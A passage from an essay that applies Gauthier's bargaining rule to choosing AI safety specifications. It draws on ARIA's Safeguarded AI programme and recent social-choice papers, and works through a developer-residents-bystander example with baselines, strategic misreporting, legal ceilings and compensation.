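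One example is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model relates the structure of molecules to disease. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen and to accept those with health benefits. For each sequence, the system must verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit.

Suppose the limit is one in a million. We may be able to prove that every accepted order stays below it, but we can't prove that one in a million is the right number. A drug company might want a looser limit so that it can order more sequences for its research, while people who could catch an escaped pathogen might want a stricter one.

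Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this in their definition. They say the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally set by collective deliberation. They add that explicit specifications make democratic oversight easier because outsiders can examine and dispute them. But people may still disagree after deliberating, and the engineers still need a limit to verify the system against.

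So far, AI companies have largely set their own limits. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) says the companies' thresholds for dangerous capabilities are ad hoc, have little justification, and differ even in the kinds of risk they cover. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) says AI has no socially accepted risk tolerance, unlike nuclear energy, whose thresholds set a precedent for other dangerous technologies.

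Verification does help with compliance. Gauthier's constrained maximizers need to know whether others will keep an agreement. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof certificate lets parties check this even if they hardly trust one another, and they compare it to the inspections that made several nuclear treaties possible. Residents who doubt a developer's honesty could ask an independent expert to check the certificate, which would tell them whether the developer had kept to the terms but not whether the terms were fair.

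### ARIA's call and the work that followed

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, asked researchers to work on this choice of terms in its 2024 funding call *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA had committed £59 million to developing "gatekeepers", which are AI systems that use world models and safety specifications to check other AI systems. The call offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months of work on the social side of the program.

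One open problem on its list, "Quantitative bargaining solutions", is which bargaining solutions or voting methods could best deal with irreconcilable differences in people's goals, preferences and tolerance for risk. The entry does not name a particular bargaining rule. Another question in the call is how to determine a society's risk curve, which shows how often people will accept accidents that kill at least a given number of people.

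ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists the six funded teams. Markus Brill of the University of Warwick leads the one closest to the bargaining question, "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems: A Social Choice Approach". Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The team wants to find out which risk thresholds and safety conditions people accept, and to combine their answers into specifications for a gatekeeper.

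The project has since supported a study of collective consent. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask each person how good the options are and which ones are acceptable. Their methods return a set of options that society can consent to, and someone later chooses from it. An option can fail because too few people accept it, a minority objects strongly, or a clearly better option is available.

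They favor the approval-weighted veto core for balancing majority support with minority protection. A group can block an option only if none of its members accepts the option and all of them rank it low enough. A group of *g* people out of *n* can always block a fraction *g*/(*n* − *g*) of the options, as long as the group is no more than half the population.

Suppose 100 people are choosing how strict a specification should be, from 0 to 1. Eighty of them accept anything, while the 20 who live nearest the system accept only 1/3 or stricter and always prefer a stricter specification. The 20 can block everything below 20/80, or 0.25. They would need five more members to block everything below 1/3. Dong and colleagues can also add a step that, if there are options everyone accepts, removes all the others. This would leave the range from 1/3 to 1 even if only one person objected to looser specifications.

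Dong and colleagues tested their methods on political elections, kidney allocation, driving dilemmas and other data. One dataset contained 319 cases in which people had judged AI answers to ethical questions. In 50 of these cases, a simple majority threshold accepted at least one answer that a minority should have been able to block, which the approval-weighted veto core never did.

This approach needs no baseline, and it gives groups influence according to their numbers rather than what they could do without an agreement. That protects weak minorities better than bargaining might, but a developer that could act alone would need a reason other than self-interest to accept the result.

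*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) comes closer to bargaining. It presents a method for finding a mixture of options that meets every party's own minimum standard. For example, a company might send 90 per cent of its traffic to a powerful but risky model and the rest to a safer one. If no mixture is acceptable to everyone, the method proves this, and the company has to find better options or add safeguards.

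None of these papers applies Gauthier's rule to a safety specification, but an application is easy to picture because the rule can start where Choo and his co-authors stop.

### The rule as an optimization

To apply the rule to a specification, we choose the specification and a number *t* together. We make *t* as large as possible, subject to this condition for every party:

utility − baseline ≥ *t* × (maximal claim − baseline).

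The largest possible *t* is the smallest relative gain at the outcome the rule selects, and 1 − *t* is the largest concession there. To find *t*, we first need each party's maximal claim, which we get by maximizing that party's utility while keeping everyone else at or above their baselines.

If the parties can mix a finite number of options, each of these steps is a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly even with thousands of parties. One program finds each party's claim, and a final one finds *t*. If several outcomes tie, leximin can choose among them.

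An example from Choo and colleagues shows what the rule adds. Three parties give these utilities to options A, B and C:

| Party | A | B | C | Minimum standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

No single option is acceptable to all three parties, but all three accept a mixture of 25 per cent A, 60 per cent B and 15 per cent C. Any acceptable mixture solves the problem that Choo and his co-authors set. If we treat the minimum standards as baselines, the mixture above gives the parties about 58, 18 and 24 per cent of their greatest possible gains. Gauthier's rule would instead choose about 22 per cent A, 62 per cent B and 16 per cent C, which gives each party a third of its greatest possible gain.

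The parties would not need to state their utilities for Gauthier's rule to be applied. Choo and colleagues only ask whether each party accepts or rejects a proposed mixture, and such answers also provide the information the rule requires. Suppose a party finds a mixture of 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B exactly as good as its baseline. Then 0.6 times its gain from A must equal 0.4 times its loss from B, so the gain is two thirds of the loss. If the party gains from some options and loses from others, enough answers of this kind fix the ratios between all its gains and losses, and relative gains depend only on those ratios. Gauthier's rule would take more questions than the methods in the paper, which can skip many parties once they have found an acceptable mixture.

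The minimum standards still need a justification. Choo and colleagues say people often judge a proposal against the system already in use, an earlier policy, or a cautious alternative. If they compare it with a risky system the developer has already deployed, they will accept even a small improvement.

### The same formula in fair learning

*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) uses this optimization in machine learning, to choose a single statistical model that has to make predictions for several groups of people. Changing the model to suit one group may make its predictions worse for another, so the paper treats the choice of model as a bargain between the groups.

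The baseline is the error from a simple default, such as predicting the average income for everyone. A group's ideal is the error from the model that fits that group best. A group's relative improvement is its relative gain, measured as a reduction in error. Han and colleagues maximize the smallest relative improvement, and use leximin when there are more than two groups.

They tested the method on 2018 census survey data from all 50 US states. Each model predicted the logarithm of full-time workers' incomes from age, education, marital status or head-of-household status. They split the workers by sex or by race, which gave 400 combinations of state, feature and grouping. For each combination, they fitted linear models with 10,001 weightings of the two groups to trace the efficient compromises.

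In 26 per cent of the combinations, one group could gain more than twice as much as the other, measured by reduction in error. In North Dakota, knowing a worker's age could reduce the error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers.

A common alternative, minimax regret, minimizes the largest gap between a group's error and its ideal. It compares these gaps in absolute units, so a small part of the non-white group's possible gain counts as much as the white group's entire possible gain. In North Dakota, it gave non-white workers 82 per cent of their possible improvement and white workers −74 per cent, so predictions for white workers were worse than the default. Relative improvement gave both groups 57 per cent.

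The same thing happened in North Dakota when the model used education to predict income for men and women. Minimax regret gave women 58 per cent of their possible improvement and men −28 per cent. Relative improvement cannot make any group worse off than the default if the default is an available model, because choosing it would give every group 0.

These are good results for the formula, but they do not show that parties of unequal power would accept it. The groups in this study are data sets, which cannot reject the agreement or deploy a model of their own, and the researchers fix the baseline before the optimization begins. Han and colleagues recommend a default that does not already favor some compromise, because a group satisfied with that compromise would have no reason to take part. A developer that can deploy its system on its own terms is in much the same position.

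The groups cannot exaggerate either, because the researchers measure every error from the data. People bargaining over a specification would have to report much of what they stand to gain or lose, and some of the accidents they worry about may be too rare to measure.

The method also requires every group to have something to gain. When a group's possible gain is small, a small error in measuring it greatly changes the relative improvement. An error of 0.1 is 1% of a possible gain of 10, but half of a possible gain of 0.2.

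### A developer and its neighbors

Suppose a developer wants an AI system to run a town's power network. The strictness *s* of the safety specification ranges from 0 to 1. The developer gains 10(1 − *s*), since safeguards cost money. The residents gain 6*s* − 2, because they benefit from the system only if it is reasonably safe. Without deployment, both get 0.

If no deployment is the baseline, the residents will reject any strictness below 1/3. The developer's maximal claim is therefore 6.67, at *s* = 1/3, and the residents' is 4, at *s* = 1. The relative gains are 1.5(1 − *s*) for the developer and 1.5*s* − 0.5 for the residents. They are equal at *s* = 2/3, where each side gets half of its claim, 3.33 for the developer and 2 for the residents.

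This is an attractive way to settle the matter if neither side can act alone. Both can see that they gain, and nobody has to decide how many units of the developer's profit are worth one unit of the residents' safety. The developer has a selfish reason to take part because it would otherwise get nothing. The dispute between Gauthier and Nash does not matter here because the two sides' gains trade off at a constant rate, so the Nash solution is also *s* = 2/3.

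The example assumes that everyone already agrees on what *s* measures. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats choosing safety measures and choosing thresholds as separate problems, and describes solving them together as an open problem. A real specification might have separate limits on blackouts, injuries and cyberattacks. The rule could choose between whole packages of limits, but each party would then have to judge a much larger set of options.

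### When the developer can deploy alone

Now suppose the developer would deploy the system at *s* = 0 if the talks failed, which would give the developer 10 and the residents −2. Any stricter specification would give the developer less than 10. Only *s* = 0 keeps both sides at or above these baselines, so the rule selects it.

Gauthier dismissed threats that would hurt the person who carried them out. But the developer would get 10 by carrying out this threat and only 3.33 under the fair agreement. The Lockean proviso would forbid the threat, but the developer has no self-interested reason to respect the proviso here.

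The residents do better if the developer needs some of their cooperation. Suppose customers and insurers avoid a system the town opposes, so the developer would gain only 4 by deploying alone. The baseline is now 4 for the developer and −2 for the residents. The maximal claims are 10 for the developer and 1.6 for the residents. The rule selects *s* = 0.3, which gives the developer 7 and the residents −0.2.

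Both sides do better under this agreement than under unilateral deployment, and each has a relative gain of one half. But the residents would have been better off if nobody had built the system. An official who reported only the relative gains would make the agreement look balanced.

### Inflated claims and false reports

Even with a fair baseline, the developer can gain by inflating its maximal claim. Suppose it claims it could earn 10 by deploying at *s* = 0. Gauthier would not allow this claim, since *s* = 0 leaves the residents below their baseline. If the parties accept it anyway, the developer's relative gain at any strictness falls to 1 − *s*, and the rule selects *s* = 0.6. The developer then gains 4 instead of 3.33, and the residents gain 1.6 instead of 2.

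This mistake is easy to make because Han and colleagues, like Chen and Hooker, count results that leave others below the baseline. Copying their formula into a negotiation over safety would give the developer the larger claim.

Both sides can also lie about what they are willing to accept. In this example, Gauthier's rule always selects the midpoint between the loosest specification the residents say they can accept and the strictest one the developer says it can accept. If both sides are honest, these limits are 1/3 and 1, so the rule selects 2/3.

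If the residents falsely say they need at least *s* = 1/2, the rule selects 0.75 and their true gain rises from 2 to 2.5. If instead the developer falsely says it would lose money above *s* = 0.8, the rule selects about 0.57 and the developer gains 4.33. If the residents insist on at least 0.85 and the developer on no more than 0.8, they reach no agreement, though both would have gained at any strictness between 1/3 and 1.

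Gauthier avoided this problem by assuming that the parties know one another's true utilities. That assumption is especially hard to defend for AI, because the developer usually knows much more than anyone else about its own costs and system. The residents have more control over what others know about their fears. When an agreement might leave a party worse off than refusing, greater caution can improve that party's terms, so residents who face such risks have a reason to exaggerate their caution.

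Other methods have not fully solved the problem. Dong and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully and leave strategic answers for future work. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* suggests using median-based methods to choose numerical thresholds, which limit the effect of outliers and strategic voting. Someone who already wants more than the median cannot raise it by asking for even more.

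But the median depends on how many people want each level of strictness, not on how much they gain or lose. If most voters are residents who prefer *s* = 1, the median is 1, and the developer gains nothing and has no reason to deploy the system, although an agreement at *s* = 2/3 would have benefited both sides.

### A bystander with nothing to gain

Suppose an accident in the network could also harm someone in the next town, who gets no electricity from it. She loses 5(1 − *s*) and cannot gain anything. If the developer and the residents leave her out and agree on *s* = 2/3, she loses 1.67. The rule's guarantee against falling below the baseline does not cover her because she is not a participant.

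If she takes part, only *s* = 1 keeps her at her baseline. The residents then gain 4 and the developer gains nothing. Her relative concession is undefined because her maximal claim equals her baseline. The developer's is undefined too, because its claim also falls to 0 once nobody may harm her. The result comes entirely from the requirement to keep everyone at or above the baseline, not from comparing relative concessions.

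She therefore has a veto if she is included and no protection if she is excluded. Neither is a good way to treat small risks to many people. Almost any useful system imposes a slight risk on someone who gets nothing from it, so giving every such person a veto would block nearly all useful systems. But if we exclude them all, the developer and the residents can shift as much of the risk as possible onto them.

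### Repairs made before the bargain

Society could change the terms on which the parties bargain and then use the rule to choose the specification. The table shows how this affects the three parties.

| Terms fixed in advance | *s* | Developer | Residents | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer may deploy alone | 0 | 10 | −2 | −5 |
| No deployment without the residents' agreement | 0.67 | 3.33 | 2 | −1.67 |
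| Bystander also has a veto | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Residents must agree and bystander may lose at most 1 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 3.08 | −0.77 |
| Residents must agree and developer must compensate bystander | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2 | 0 |

The most direct repair is to set the baseline by law, forbidding deployment until the affected parties agree. The developer gives up 6.67 if it accepts *s* = 2/3 instead of deploying alone, so it will obey if it expects to lose more than that by breaking the law. Bargaining can then work much as Gauthier intended.

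But mutual advantage can't justify the law to the developer, because the developer is worse off with the law than without it. The residents have to rely on political power or moral argument to get the law passed, and the developer may have enough influence to stop them.

A national law also has limited reach. If a foreign company would deploy a similar system anyway, refusing one developer permission does not leave the residents at 0. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that differences between companies' thresholds can lead to a race to the bottom. Countries with different laws could have the same problem, and an agreement among them would need its own baseline.

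A legal ceiling on risk protects the bystander without giving her a veto over everything. Suppose the law caps her loss at 1, which requires a strictness of at least 0.8. The developer's maximal claim falls from 6.67 to 2, while the residents' stays at 4. The rule then selects a strictness of about 0.85, which is higher than the law requires.

The rule depends on options that nobody chooses, so a ceiling on the bystander's loss can change the result even if it still permits the old agreement. A ceiling of 2.5 allows any strictness from 0.5 upward, including the old agreement of 2/3. But it also lowers the developer's claim to 5, so the rule selects 0.71, while the Nash solution stays at 2/3.

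The developer therefore has a reason to oppose even ceilings that would have allowed the agreement it expected, and the residents have a reason to support them. This is a disadvantage if one body sets the ceilings and another runs the bargaining.

A ceiling can limit either society's total risk or each person's risk, and the choice matters. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* cites Starr's distinction between societal and individual risk, which often conflict. In a region of a million people, a limit of one expected death per century keeps the average risk very low, but if the whole risk falls on ten people who live beside a power station, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from it every year. A risk curve for the whole society would not show this, so the bystander needs an individual limit as well.

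Someone still has to choose these limits. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report what a safety boundary excludes, who defined it and whether it affects some populations disproportionately. It adds that both the boundary and the method of combining preferences may need a participatory or institutional justification. The veto methods in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* could help here, because they give the developer no extra influence for being able to deploy alone. The parties could then bargain over the specifications that remain.

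If the developer has to compensate the bystander for her loss, its gain becomes 5(1 − *s*). This halves both its gain at every strictness and its maximal claim, so the rule still selects *s* = 2/3. The developer gains 1.67, the residents gain 2 and the bystander loses nothing.

Broader payments can change the specification. Suppose the numbers are sums of money, and the developer and the residents can pay each other but ignore the bystander. Their total gain is 8 − 4*s*, which is largest at *s* = 0. The developer could then pay the residents 6, leaving each with 4. Both would be better off than at *s* = 2/3, but the bystander would lose 5.

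If they also have to cover the bystander's loss, the total gain is 3 + *s*, which is largest at *s* = 1. The residents could then pay the developer 2, so that both gain 2 and nobody loses. So whether payments lead to the loosest or the strictest specification depends on whether the bystander has a right to compensation.

Compensation works best when money can repair the damage and the victims are easy to identify. It cannot bring back the dead, and a large accident could cost more than the developer owns. The developer would then bear only part of the loss it caused, so it would prefer a looser specification than if it had to pay in full.

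### Agreements that are not based on power

Some AI researchers want to base alignment on fair agreement rather than self-interested bargaining. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024), which ARIA's call cites, argues that AI systems should follow normative standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate and agree on its standards. An AI assistant, for example, would follow different standards from an AI system that runs a power network.

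They also criticize the idea that a utility scale can represent everything people value. Some values may be incommensurable, meaning a person cannot always rank one above the other or treat them as equal. A resident may be unable to say what risk of death would exactly offset the benefit of cheaper electricity. If so, she has no exact relative gain, and the optimization lacks an input. Gauthier's rule avoids comparing utilities between people, but it still requires each person to compare all of her own concerns.

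*Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine et al., 2025) proposes that AI systems estimate what rational parties would agree to, because negotiating over every decision a system makes would take people too much time and effort. The system would use quick rules of thumb when those are good enough and reason more carefully when the extra effort is worthwhile. Minimax relative concession could be one way to make this estimate, at least where the parties' gains are easy to measure.

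Both proposals belong to a broadly contractualist approach, which looks for terms that people could justify to one another. The bystander is better placed under this approach than in Gauthier's theory, because the others owe her a justification even if they don't need her cooperation. The approach also gives a developer that cares about justifying its conduct a reason not to deploy alone, but a law would still be needed to stop developers that don't care.

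Contractualists also have to decide how strict the specification should be. At *s* = 2/3 the bystander can object that she loses 1.67 and gets nothing for it. If the parties move to *s* = 1 for her sake, the developer can object that it loses its entire gain of 3.33. To decide which objection is stronger, contractualists have to compare how much these losses matter to two different parties, and Gauthier designed his rule to avoid that comparison.
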